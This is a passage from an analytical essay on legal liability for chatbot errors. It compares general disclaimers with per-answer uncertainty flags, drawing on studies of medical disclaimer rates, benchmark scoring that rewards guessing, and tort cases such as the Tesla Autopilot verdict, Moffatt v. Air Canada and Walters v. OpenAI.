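*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) explains the origin of the term Selbst borrowed. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In the accidents Elish describes, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a whole system's failure, which protects the technology's reputation.

Her first example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in a key tank, so the operators relied on misleading readings from another tank. They shut off the emergency pumps because they thought there was too much water, and more than a third of the uranium core melted. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* attributed the accident mainly to human error in a front-page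 headline. The operators did make mistakes, but they were relying on a display that other people had designed.

Elish contrasts this with the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. If a technician typed certain commands too quickly, the machine delivered a dose but displayed an error indicating that it had not, so the technician gave the dose again. The manufacturer was blamed. Elish suggests this was because months of investigation had taken place before the story became public, and because the technicians had no way to know that anything was wrong, apart from patients' complaints of pain. The operators at Three Mile Island, by contrast, knew that the system was malfunctioning but did not have the information they needed to correct it.

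These cases differ in much the same way as a disclaimer and a missed flag. Someone who reads "ChatGPT can make mistakes" knows that something may be wrong but not which answer to check, much like the operators at Three Mile Island. Someone who sees no flag on a wrong answer is closer to the Therac-25 technician, because the display has given false reassurance. If jurors react as the public did, they will blame the user more in the first situation and the developer more in the second, which is the direction the worked example assumes. We can't infer from these cases whether the shares are 40% and 90%, though, and Elish stresses that her subject is public perceptions of blame rather than legal liability.

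Tschider applies a similar idea to the law. Companies often describe a person who takes part in an automated decision as a "human in the loop," whose job is to catch the machine's mistakes. Tschider argues that this person can also serve as a liability shield. The company uses its contracts, manuals and labels to make the person responsible for supervising the system. When the system fails, the company blames the person for not supervising it.

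Tesla is Tschider's main example. Its manuals told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and be ready to act at all times, even when using Full Self-Driving. According to Tschider, this strategy had helped Tesla defeat most of the lawsuits over crashes by 2024. (The Florida verdict against Tesla came a year later, and the bystanders who won it had no duty to supervise the car.) Tschider thinks most users cannot do what these documents require, because they don't know how the system works and tend to trust it too much. Tschider adds that companies that can shift liability onto users "have less incentive to test and monitor AI safety." Calibration is a form of testing, so this is very close to the argument about flags.

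Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) make a related complaint about the AI industry in *Unsafe at any AUC*. They study disasters such as the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* and conclude that safety depends on the whole system of people, organizations and incentives around a machine. They argue that many current approaches to AI safety concentrate on improving the model and end up "laundering responsibility for safety" to front-line developers or users. This criticism could apply to flags as well as disclaimers, because a flag shows users where to look but still leaves them to find and pay for the check.

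### Mistakes that designers can expect

A more general argument for holding developers responsible starts from the claim that user errors are often design problems. In a classic example from aircraft design, the levers for the flaps and the landing gear looked alike and sat side by side, so pilots sometimes pulled the wrong one and retracted the wheels on the runway. Telling pilots to be more careful would have helped a little, but attaching a small rubber wheel to the landing gear lever, so that they could recognize it by touch, worked much better.

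Any one pilot can avoid pulling the wrong lever by paying attention, but over thousands of landings, some pilot will pull it. Similarly, each chatbot user could check any given answer, but nobody should expect all of them to check all 10,000 answers. A developer makes a design change once, while users have to be careful every time. On this view, the law should usually place the loss on the developer even when the user was careless, because only the developer can reduce the total number of mistakes by much. Developers could keep selling products that were worth more to customers than the harm they caused, paying for the remaining injuries and raising prices to cover the cost.

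Opponents reply that this leaves out people's agency. Adults choose to use knives, ladders and cars, knowing these can hurt them. Someone who reads a clear flag and carries on anyway has made a decision, and it seems odd to call that decision a flaw in the product. The user is also often the person who can prevent the harm most easily, since a tenant facing eviction knows how much is at stake and a patient knows which pills are in the cupboard.

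The reply is stronger for deliberate misuse than for carelessness. Someone who tricks a chatbot into producing a forged document will look for a way around every safeguard, and could avoid the harm by not committing fraud. A tired person who trusts a wrong answer is not trying to get around anything, and a flag might well be enough to stop them. The agency argument also depends on what the user knew. Someone who ignores a flag has chosen to take a specific risk in a way that someone who acts on one of 10,000 identical-looking answers has not. So respect for users' choices is a good reason to hold them responsible for ignoring flags, but a much weaker reason to hold them responsible for ignoring disclaimers.

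### The assumptions that carry the result

The calculation depends most on the assumption that courts give weight to disclaimers. If juries put 90% of the fault on the developer despite the disclaimer, the developer would owe $405,000 under pure comparative fault, and flags would save it $305,000, more than the $250,000 of harm they prevent. The two amounts are equal when the developer's share of the fault under the disclaimer is about 78%. Below that, liability gives the developer too little reason to build flags.

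Under the 50% cut-off, a much smaller change is enough. When the developer's share of the fault is 40%, it pays nothing with a disclaimer and $90,000 with flags. At 55%, the user is no longer barred, so the developer pays $247,500 with a disclaimer, and flags save it $157,500. Tschider gives one reason to doubt that a disclaimer will always work. A company arguing that the user accepted the risk usually has to show that the user knew of the specific danger and how serious it was, and many courts do not accept consent to a risk described in broad terms. A flag on the painkiller answer would come closer to meeting that test than a general warning about mistakes.

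The example also assumes that users mostly ignore disclaimers. *The Transparency Trap* (2026), an exploratory study, raises the possibility that people stop noticing a warning they see repeatedly, or even trust the system more because of it. But the incentive problem remains even if users are more careful. If the disclaimer leads them to check half of all answers, they act on 250 errors, and the developer's 40% share comes to $100,000, the same as it would pay with flags. Flags would still prevent $50,000 of harm and, at $20 a check, save users $85,000 in unnecessary checking, but they wouldn't lower the developer's liability.

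Finally, the argument assumes that buyers will not pay for better signals. In the original example, flags save users $170,000, or $17 per answer, in losses that no court would make the developer pay. Users who knew this would pay up to $17 more per answer for a chatbot with flags. The developer could then collect the full $250,000 benefit, $80,000 through lower liability and the rest through higher prices, so it would build the flags whenever they were worth building. This would also work under the complete bar, where users would gain $350,000 from flags, more than enough to cover the developer's extra $100,000 in liability.

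Users probably don't know this. Robert Prentice and Mark Roszkowski, whose work Hanson and Kysar also discuss, argue that manufacturers have no incentive to spend money preventing risks that consumers do not perceive. AI companies do little to make these risks visible. Stanford Law School's *Fixing the Galactic Disclaimer Problem in AI Warranties* criticizes developers for advertising their products with grandiose claims while putting their real doubts in warranty terms that almost nobody reads. A customer who compares two chatbots will find much the same disclaimer on both, even if one makes ten times as many mistakes. But some customers can measure reliability for themselves. A hospital or bank that tests several systems before buying one may well pay extra for flags that work, however the law treats careless users.

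## The case that competition and training matter more than liability

One common kind of disclaimer has become much rarer in chatbots' medical answers. If liability were the main reason for general disclaimers, chatbots should show them most where a wrong answer can injure someone, as in medicine. The decline fits another explanation, in which tort law is too weak a pressure to matter much. Developers want a product that people like using, and the way they train and test models rewards a confident guess over an admission of uncertainty.

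### Disclaimers inside medical answers

In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) collected 500 medical questions that people often search for online, with 100 each on symptoms and treatment, emergencies, drug safety, mental health, and test results. They added 500 mammograms, 500 chest X-rays and 500 pictures of skin conditions. In early 2025, they gave models from several developers each question and image three times, then searched the answers for statements that the model was not a medical professional or was not qualified to give medical advice.

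| Release year of the models | Answers to medical questions with a disclaimer |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 0.97% |

For images, the reported share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 19.6% for 2023 models to 1.05% for 2025 models. The 2025 figure is doubtful. The separate rates reported for the four 2025 models average about 10%, because Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash still added a disclaimer to 69% of its answers about chest X-rays.

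Even the oldest model would probably not have included a disclaimer in its answer to the woman who asked about a painkiller. It added one to 80.7% of its answers on mental health but only 0.3% of those on drug safety.

Liability does not easily explain the speed of some changes. On mammograms, the disclaimer rate for OpenAI's GPT-4o fell from 11.7% in the May 2024 version to 1.7% in August and zero in November. Tort law rarely changes that quickly, but a company can retrain a model in weeks. Sharma and colleagues also found that models which read the images more accurately gave fewer disclaimers. Developers may have thought better models needed fewer warnings, or the two trends may have coincided.

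The study has three important limits. GPT-3.5 Turbo is the only model representing 2022, so the decline across several companies' models starts at 12.4%. The researchers tested the models through the developers' programming interface (API), not the apps that patients use. They also did not count advice to see a doctor.

### What later studies counted

In *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026) put 227 real patients' questions to four models in July 2025. Of the 908 answers, 97% indicated that the user should consult a medical professional.

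*Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026), a much larger follow-up, separates the two kinds of statement. It collected 35,055 answers from 41 models about 19 mental health cases. Of these answers, 85% recommended a professional and 11% said the model was not qualified to give medical advice. The second statement appeared in under 2% of answers from 21 of the models and in 91% of answers from Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Plus, with no clear pattern across generations.

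Disclaimer rates also depend on the questions asked. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which gave disclaimers in 80.7% of mental health answers in the earlier study, gave them in only 12% when Flathers and colleagues wrote to it as a patient. In *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models*, a study of hip X-rays in cerebral palsy, GPT-4o added disclaimers to 96.9% of its answers. So the fall from 26.3% to 0.97% is good evidence about one set of questions and one form of words, but not about chatbots in general.

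Testing the models through the API probably didn't exaggerate the decline. Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges of Auditing*, sent 50 patient questions to the same OpenAI models through the API and through ChatGPT, and counted answers in which the model limited its role with "I can't" or "I cannot." For GPT-5.4, the rate was 42% through the API and 24.7% in ChatGPT. For GPT-5.3, it was 10% through the API and 6% in ChatGPT, a difference that could be due to chance, and 0.8% in ChatGPT Health, a version for personal health questions. If anything, people using the app seem to see fewer such statements than researchers using the API.

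Advice to consult a professional works as a disclaimer when it appears in nearly every medical answer, although Reis and colleagues found stronger wording for more urgent cases, so it carries some information about the stakes. The advice may also be more useful to a defendant than "I am not a doctor," because a user who ignored it will look more careless than one who was told only that the chatbot isn't a doctor. Developers could therefore still care about liability despite the decline that Sharma and colleagues measured. But it is hard to explain by liability why one company puts a disclaimer on nine answers in ten and another puts it on almost none.

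### Moving the warning out of the way

In March 2026, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* announcement promised "fewer disclaimers," citing user complaints that the previous model could seem overly cautious or preachy. In MIT Technology Review's *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren't doctors*, MIT researcher Pat Pataranutaporn suggests that companies competing for users may also drop disclaimers to win trust, because people who worry less about errors will use the product more.

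Caution can put people off even when it is medically sound. In *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (2026), a study in urban India, some participants expected medical advice to end in a prescription. One called a chatbot that recommended rest "too passive."

Defenders of the liability explanation can reply that companies have moved their disclaimers from every answer, where they annoy people, to a line under the chat window or a clause in the terms of service, where they hardly affect anyone. Companies were still disclaiming responsibility in November 2025, according to the terms that Pandit and colleagues examined. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, are an example of less prominent warnings. Google says the summaries tell people when they should seek expert advice, but Gregory's 2026 Guardian article, *Google puts users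 at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*, reported that no such disclaimer appears when users are first shown medical advice.

This reply is fairly convincing about why general disclaimers exist, but less so about where companies put them. A company that thought only about lawsuits would put the warning beside the answer about the painkiller, where the user could hardly claim to have missed it. Putting it elsewhere gives up some legal protection for a more pleasant product. Liability and product appeal probably both matter, but it is hard to measure how much each matters, because people in Maryland and California use much the same chatbots under very different negligence rules.

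Removing disclaimers would matter less if something more informative had replaced them. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of wrong answers contained no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and unhedged ones 40%, so hedging carried only a little information. Given one right and one wrong answer, a user who relied on the hedging would correctly identify the wrong one about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

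### Tests that reward guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) attribute confident errors to how developers build and test models. In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text. This works well for spelling, which follows patterns, but poorly for arbitrary facts such as an obscure person's birthday. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong at this stage.

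Later training could teach the model to admit that it doesn't know. But developers compare models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know," so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know," while the tenth could give partial credit.

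Suppose one version of the chatbot answers all 10,000 questions, getting 9,500 right and 500 wrong. Another version says "I don't know" to the 1,000 questions whose answers would have been flagged, including 600 it would have got right. It gives 8,900 right answers and 100 wrong ones.

| Points lost for each wrong answer | Score if it answers everything | Score if it declines the 1,000 doubtful questions |
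|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,500 | 8,900 |
| 1 | 9,000 | 8,800 |
| 3 | 8,000 | 8,600 |
| 9 | 5,000 | 8,000 |

With no penalty for errors, the second version scores 600 points less, although it makes 80% fewer mistakes. It scores higher once the penalty exceeds 1.5 points per error. If a model has a probability *p* of being right and loses *L* points for an error, answering earns *p* − (1 − *p*)*L* points on average. Declining earns zero, so answering is better only if *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). Kalai and colleagues therefore propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in benchmark questions and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each error. A threshold of 75% gives a penalty of three points.

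In a later version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested how scoring only accuracy affects a developer's choices. They gave 4,326 factual questions to four leading models and tried a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and declines if the two answers disagree. The safeguard reduced errors in all four models, but it also reduced their accuracy. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 49% to 42%, although its score rose from 0.05 to 0.28 points per question when one point was deducted per error. A developer that looked only at accuracy would have rejected the safeguard. When the researchers stated the scoring rule in the question, the safeguard improved scores at every penalty they tried, including zero.

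Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI when they published the 2025 paper, and blaming the industry's tests is convenient for a developer. The paper's arithmetic is still right, but its argument explains missing "I don't know" answers better than missing flags. A model that answers a multiple-choice question and adds a 60% confidence score gets the same mark as one that leaves the score out. Adding a flag therefore isn't penalized the way declining to answer is, but a developer gains nothing on the leaderboard by spending money on one.

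Evaluation has changed only a little since. According to *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026), four dominant benchmarks still gave no reward for declining to answer. One public leaderboard, AA-Omniscience, subtracts points for errors. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) recalculated published results with different penalties and found that the rankings can reverse. With a penalty of less than one point per error, a model that answered 16% of questions correctly overtook one that answered 39% correctly, presumably because it made far fewer errors. According to the same paper, training with a penalty can go wrong if the model makes too many errors at the start, because it may learn to decline every question.

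Human judgment may add to the pressure. Developers often ask people to compare pairs of answers, train a second model to predict which one they will prefer, and then train the chatbot to score well with that second model. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports, citing earlier research, that these raters often prefer confident answers to hedged ones, and that the chatbot picks up this preference. A chart that Kalai and colleagues reprint from OpenAI offers some indirect support. Before this training, GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy, but afterwards the match was worse. The chart doesn't show whether the raters' preferences caused the change.

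### Whether more liability would outweigh these pressures

None of these incentives is fixed. A developer can choose its own scoring rule for training, whatever rule the public leaderboards use, and methods of training for calibration exist. It would have a reason to use them if confident errors cost it enough money. How much they cost depends mainly on how many injured users sue.

Suppose the chatbot's developer earns $1 from each of the 10,000 answers, and one injured user in a hundred sues successfully. Under pure comparative fault, flags saved the developer $80,000 when every injured user sued, so they now save it $800. The developer will leave flags out if they annoy users enough to cost it more than 8% of its $10,000 in earnings. If one injured user in ten sues successfully, flags save $8,000, and the developer will keep them unless they cost it more than 80% of its earnings. Liability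 can outweigh product appeal, but only if claims are much more common than they probably are now.

More claims won't help if the liability rule discourages uncertainty flags. Under the 50% cut-off, flags increase what the developer pays, so making it easier to sue would only give developers a stronger reason to leave them out.

The rule also affects how readily a developer should let its model guess. In the version with only a disclaimer, juries put 40% of the fault on the developer. If one injured user in a hundred sues, each wrong answer that someone acts on costs the developer $4 on average. Since the developer earns $1 per answer, it gains $1 from a right answer and loses $3 on a wrong one. These are the same incentives as a test with a three-point penalty for wrong answers, so the developer should let the model answer only when it is more than 75% confident. Under the 50% cut-off, the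 user recovers nothing and the developer earns its $1 either way, so a court penalizes a wrong guess no more than an ordinary benchmark does.

Higher liability may also produce refusals instead of flags, the outcome Ramakrishnan warns about. If one injured user in ten sues, a wrong answer costs the developer $40, and answering with just a disclaimer is profitable only when the chance of error is below 2.5%.

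Competition could reward reliability without help from the courts if customers could see which systems are reliable. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) tested how people respond when they can. Its 330 participants judged skin images, loan applications and hotel reviews over 30 rounds. In each round, they could decide for themselves or hand the decision to one of ten AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones, the "lemons," only 15%. Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others saw an accuracy label, which was useful but imperfect because a third of the lemons also had a high score.

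The labels didn't make people use AI more often, but they helped them avoid the low-quality systems, or "lemons". When three of the ten systems were lemons, participants with labels got about 1.2 more decisions right out of every ten. With six lemons the gain was about 0.8, and with nine it was too small to distinguish from chance. Another group saw enough information to identify a good system with certainty, but delegated only 58% of their decisions to AI.

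This moderately supports the idea that competition can reward honesty, because a developer that could prove its chatbot was more reliable would probably take customers from its rivals. But the labels described whole systems, not single answers, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether customers would reward flags. The researchers also fixed the systems' prices and quality, so no seller could respond by improving its product or hiding a bad score. Real developers can do both, and their customers have no such label. A law requiring one might do more for competition than a larger damages award, though users would still have to guess which answers to check.

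## Whether disclaimers and user carelessness reduce what developers pay

The calculations so far have assumed that juries put 60% of the fault on a user who ignores a disclaimer. No court appears to have decided yet how much fault such a user bears when a chatbot's wrong answer injures them. The nearest evidence comes from the general law of defective products and from rulings about a false accusation, an airline ticket and a car crash.

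A developer can use a disclaimer in court as a warning that made the product reasonably safe, as a contract term in which the user accepted the risk, or as proof that the user was careless not to check. Courts and legislatures are fairly hostile to the contract argument in cases of physical injury, but they have done much less to limit the carelessness argument.

### Failure to warn

In a failure-to-warn claim, the claimant argues that a company is liable because its warnings were missing or inadequate. Section 2 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), which updated the 1965 summary containing comment j, requires her to show that reasonable warnings would have reduced a foreseeable risk and that the product was not reasonably safe without them. She also has to show that a better warning would have changed what she did.

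Few people can prove what they would have done if adequately warned, so many states presume that people read and follow adequate warnings. A claimant who received no adequate warning can ask the court to presume that she would have followed one. A company that gave an adequate warning can use the same presumption to argue, as comment j allows, that it was entitled to expect people to follow it. Both arguments depend on whether a sentence like "ChatGPT can make mistakes" is an adequate warning.

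A ruling in the Tesla case suggests that an on-screen message may not be an adequate warning. In June 2025, before the trial, Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida (2025) refused to treat the messages on the car's screen as adequate as a matter of law. The messages told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and be prepared to take over. In Florida, a warning should mention the danger of misusing the product, such as serious injury or death. These messages only told drivers what to do, so she classed them as instructions.

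ChatGPT's disclaimer has a similar weakness, because it mentions no consequence. The Florida standard also requires a warning strong enough to produce "caution commensurate with the potential danger." A fixed disclaimer can hardly meet that standard for every answer. A flag could also fail if it only gives an instruction, such as "Check this answer with a pharmacist." A careful developer would add that the wrong combination of drugs can cause serious bleeding.

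Companies don't have to warn people about obvious dangers, and Tesla argued that every driver knows the danger of not watching the road. But the judge thought the question was whether the danger of relying on Autopilot to avoid a collision was obvious to drivers. George McGee, the driver, had testified that he thought of Autopilot as a copilot that would avoid crashes. Nearly 7% of people in Tesla's own survey believed the name "Autopilot" meant the car could drive itself, and Tesla's chief executive had called cars with Autopilot safer than human drivers.

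A chatbot developer will probably argue that everyone knows chatbots make mistakes. That may be true, but the woman on blood thinners needed to know that the confident answer she got about her medicine might be wrong. If the developer had advertised its chatbot as a reliable source of health information, her lawyer could use the advertising much as the claimants used Tesla's.

Her bigger problem is that she never read the small print. In Florida, someone who has not read a warning usually cannot claim that its wording was inadequate, because better wording would not have reached them. McGee had not read the owner's manual either, although it contained pages of apparently clear warnings. The judge still left the issue to the jury, because an expert had testified that Tesla's electronic manual was hard to access. If McGee had not read it because of the format Tesla chose, Tesla could not rely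 on his failure to read it.

The woman could make this argument more easily than McGee's victims could, because she read the chatbot's answer and would have seen a warning inside it. Developers that moved their disclaimers out of answers to make chatbots more pleasant have strengthened her argument somewhat.

### A missing flag as a design defect

She could also argue that the chatbot should have had flags. Under the 1998 Restatement, a product's design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced its foreseeable risks and leaving that design out made the product not reasonably safe. Under comment l to section 2, a manufacturer that can reasonably adopt a safer design generally has to do so, and may not substitute a warning that leaves a significant risk. The comment's reasons are that warnings may not reach users, and that users who see them may be inattentive or have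 little motivation to follow them.

This closely matches the argument against general disclaimers. In the worked example, flags that cost $150,000 prevented $250,000 of harm, so a developer that chose the disclaimer would have left out a safety feature worth more than it cost. But the Restatement is not law, and states have adopted it unevenly. Sharkey (2024) notes in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* that few have adopted its demanding requirement of a reasonable alternative design. Most weigh a design's risks against its benefits in some form, and a flag that works would be good evidence under that test too.

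It is uncertain whether a flag counts as design, since it is also a kind of warning. The claimants in the Tesla case argued both that the car's driver-monitoring system was badly designed and that it gave too little warning. They said the design was bad because the system measured force on the steering wheel, when a camera would have detected sooner that McGee was not paying attention. Deciding when to show an alert is an engineering problem, for a chatbot as much as for a car, and comment l should apply to it.

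Judge Bloom let the design claim go to trial. She found enough evidence that Autopilot's design had led drivers to become complacent and rely on it too much, and that Tesla had let them use Autopilot in conditions where the company knew it was unlikely to work. She also rejected Tesla's argument that McGee was indisputably the sole cause. He had admitted that driving safely was his responsibility, but an injury can have several legal causes. On this reasoning, a user's over-reliance can be part of the claim against the developer if the design encouraged it.

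According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, the victims' losses came to about $129 million. The jury put 67% of the fault on McGee, which reduced what Tesla owed for those losses by roughly $86 million. His share of the fault did not reduce the punitive damages, which the jury imposed on Tesla alone.

In July 2026, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief supporting Tesla's appeal to the Eleventh Circuit. They want the court to overturn the verdict, or at least limit punitive damages to about $128 million, three times Tesla's share of the compensation.

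In their own brief, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and other business groups argue that the jury punished Tesla for adding one safety technology without adding more, and that other companies will respond by leaving such technologies out. Chatbot developers could easily use the same argument. The claimants said the car should have blocked Autopilot on unsuitable roads, monitored the driver with a camera and braked for hazards outside its lane. The business groups reply that these features were not standard in 2019 and that some would have created new dangers, such as braking for hazards that were not there.

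A developer that adds flags faces much the same risk, since users will complain about the errors it didn't flag. Whether those complaints succeed depends on what the claimant has to prove. If she only has to show that some better system was imaginable, the business groups have a point. If she has to show that a better system was available, affordable and safer overall, a developer that built the best flags it reasonably could should win. Claimants with small losses will often be unable to prove this, because Florida requires expert testimony to establish a design defect and nobody will hire an expert in model calibration to recover $1,000.

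Tesla's warnings have helped it more against claims by drivers. In April 2023, a Los Angeles jury rejected a claim by Justine Hsu, whose Tesla hit a median while she was using Autopilot. Jurors told Reuters afterward that Tesla had clearly warned drivers that the car did not drive itself. The victims in *Benavides* were bystanders, but the two cases differ in too many other ways to tell how much that affected the verdicts.

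### User fault in product claims

Section 17 of the 1998 Restatement lets courts reduce a product liability award if the claimant's carelessness combined with the defect to cause the harm. The state's ordinary rules then determine the size of the reduction. But under comment d, buyers are not usually careless if they fail to look for a defect in a new product, because they generally have no reason to expect one. The developer would reply that its disclaimer gave the user a reason to expect defects. Courts have not yet decided whether such a general notice is enough.

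Some states still follow a stricter distinction from the 1965 Restatement. Under comment n to section 402A, a claimant's failure to discover a defect, or guard against the possibility of one, is no defense to strict product liability. But a claimant who voluntarily and unreasonably goes ahead despite a known danger may lose the whole claim.

This could matter a great deal in Maryland, whose highest court held in *Ellsworth v. Sherne Lingerie* (1985) that contributory negligence is no defense to a strict liability claim. The woman on blood thinners might recover all $100,000 there by proving that the chatbot was a defective product, even if the complete bar defeated her negligence claim. The bar is harder to avoid in Virginia and North Carolina, which do not recognize strict product liability.

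The distinction in comment n also changes the developer's incentives. A user who acts on an answer that carries only a general disclaimer has, at most, failed to guard against a possible defect, while one who ignores a flag has probably gone ahead despite a known danger. Suppose all the injured users in the worked example prove a defect, and their losses are physical injuries or property damage, which product liability covers.

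| What the user saw | Total loss | Developer pays under comment n |
|---|---|---|
| A disclaimer only | $450,000 | $450,000 |
| A flag, which the user ignored | $100,000 | $0 |
| No flag, on a chatbot that uses flags | $100,000 | $100,000 |

Under contributory negligence, flags save the developer $350,000, compared with only $80,000 under ordinary comparative fault. The $350,000 saving exceeds the $250,000 of harm the flags prevent, so the rule gives developers a strong incentive to use them, provided that claimants can prove a defect.

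### Whether a wrong answer is a product

Courts may not reach the question of disclaimers or user carelessness, because they have long refused to treat information as a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people had relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which wild mushrooms were safe to eat, and both needed liver transplants. The Ninth Circuit ruled for the publisher, reasoning that product liability covered the physical book but not the ideas in it.

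The EU's Court of Justice reached a similar result in a 2021 case against the Austrian newspaper publisher Krone-Verlag. A health column had recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader suffered a toxic reaction. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot's wrong advice about a painkiller looks uncomfortably similar to the column's.

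Sharkey thinks courts should stop relying on old distinctions between goods and services, or tangible and intangible things, and instead ask whether the technology exposes society to grave and widespread harm. She points out that product liability has adapted before, first to cars and then to mass production, and that some courts already allow product liability claims against social media platforms even though users' own behavior contributes to the harm.

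A federal judge in Florida took a narrower approach in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (May 2025), which a mother brought after her teenage son's death. The judge allowed product liability claims about defects in the Character.AI app, but not about the ideas and expression in its conversations. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed this distinction. If other courts accept it, users would do better to sue over a missing uncertainty flag than over a wrong answer, because the missing flag is much closer to a defect in the app, while the falsity of the answer is a matter of content.

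Sharkey also describes duties that continue after a sale. A manufacturer may have to keep testing its product and warn users of substantial risks it discovers later. Once a chatbot developer's records show a high error rate on questions about drug interactions, a disclaimer written before anyone knew this might no longer be enough. A duty to test also gives developers less reason to avoid measuring reliability, since they cannot safely defend themselves by saying they didn't know about the errors.

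### The customer who should have checked

If a wrong answer costs someone money but causes no physical harm, product liability usually doesn't apply. The natural claim is negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving someone false information that they reasonably rely on. Because reasonable reliance is part of the claim, a user who relied on the answer unreasonably cannot establish it.

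The best-known chatbot case of this kind is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travelers. It answered that customers could apply within 90 days of buying a ticket, even if they had already traveled, but the airline did not accept applications after travel. Moffatt paid full fare for two flights, and Air Canada refused to refund the difference.

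Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on its website, and the chatbot's answer did link to the right page. The tribunal rejected this argument because the airline had not explained why customers should "double-check" one part of its website against another, or why the linked page was more trustworthy than the chatbot. It found that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer and awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

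The tribunal's approach favors users more than the Hand test does. If the time a customer spends following a link is worth ten cents, the Hand test would expect the customer to follow it whenever the chance of a C$650 error is above about one in 6,500. The tribunal instead asked whether Moffatt had any reason to suspect that the chatbot was less reliable than the rest of the site, and found none. It did not weigh the cost of checking.

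A general disclaimer might have supplied that reason, but the tribunal mentioned no warning beside the chatbot. Air Canada also tried to rely on its contract terms but did not produce them, so the tribunal rejected that defense. The case is therefore good evidence that a business cannot blame its own chatbot or expect customers to check its website for errors, but weak evidence about how disclaimers affect liability. A small-claims tribunal's decision also does not bind other courts.

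English courts have enforced some disclaimers on advice and rejected others. In *Hedley Byrne v. Heller* (1963), a bank gave a favorable credit reference "without responsibility," and an advertising agency that relied on it lost about £17,000. The House of Lords accepted that careless advice could create liability, but the bank's disclaimer defeated the claim. In *Smith v. Eric S. Bush* (1989), a surveyor who had disclaimed responsibility negligently valued a modest house for a mortgage lender, and the buyer relied on the report. The Lords refused to enforce the disclaimer because it was not fair and reasonable under the *Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977*. One reason was that buyers of cheap houses could not easily afford a second survey. A tenant who consults a chatbot because a lawyer costs $300 is in a similar position.

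The *Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms*, from a group of legal experts called the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, addresses how these principles apply to AI. It does not bind courts, but English judges may well consult it. As Slaughter and May summarize it, a court would probably treat a chatbot on a company's website as speaking for the company. Someone who merely passes on output as AI-generated, with no knowledge or belief about it, probably takes no responsibility for its accuracy. A pharmacy chain with its own chatbot would therefore find it harder to disclaim an answer about painkillers than the developer of a general assistant would.

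The taskforce also suggests that judges look for carelessness in a system's design, testing and deployment rather than in the output itself. A claimant could therefore argue that a developer was careless if it could have marked doubtful answers at little expense but did not, even if the particular error was unavoidable.

Misrepresentation claims will be difficult for people who never saw the answer. Judge Bloom dismissed the one against Tesla because Florida law requires the claimants themselves to have relied on the false statement, and the victims standing beside the road had not. The father who takes the painkiller on his daughter's advice could have the same problem.

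### What *Walters v. OpenAI* decided

The most direct judicial support for disclaimers comes from a defamation case. In 2023, Frederick Riehl, a journalist, asked ChatGPT to summarize a real lawsuit involving a gun rights group. ChatGPT falsely stated that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia and lost in May 2025.

Goldman (2025), in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, separates the ruling's three grounds. The court first held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as a statement of fact without checking it, partly because of OpenAI's repeated disclaimers. Riehl also knew from experience that ChatGPT invented things, knew that the lawsuit was more recent than the model's data, and found the accusation suspicious. He established within 90 minutes that it was false.

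The court's second ground was that Walters had not shown fault. He offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done, and the court refused to find a company negligent merely because it knew its system could make mistakes. The court also treated Walters as a public figure, so he had to prove "actual malice," meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded that possibility. OpenAI's efforts to reduce errors and warn users counted against him. The third ground, that Walters had conceded he suffered no actual damages, was unrelated to disclaimers.

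OpenAI's arguments went beyond what the court needed to decide. It argued that responsible use of AI includes checking the facts, that a warning about inaccurate information appeared directly below the text box, and that its terms required users to verify the output and "take ultimate responsibility" for it. These arguments concern user fault, although the user, Riehl, was not the plaintiff.

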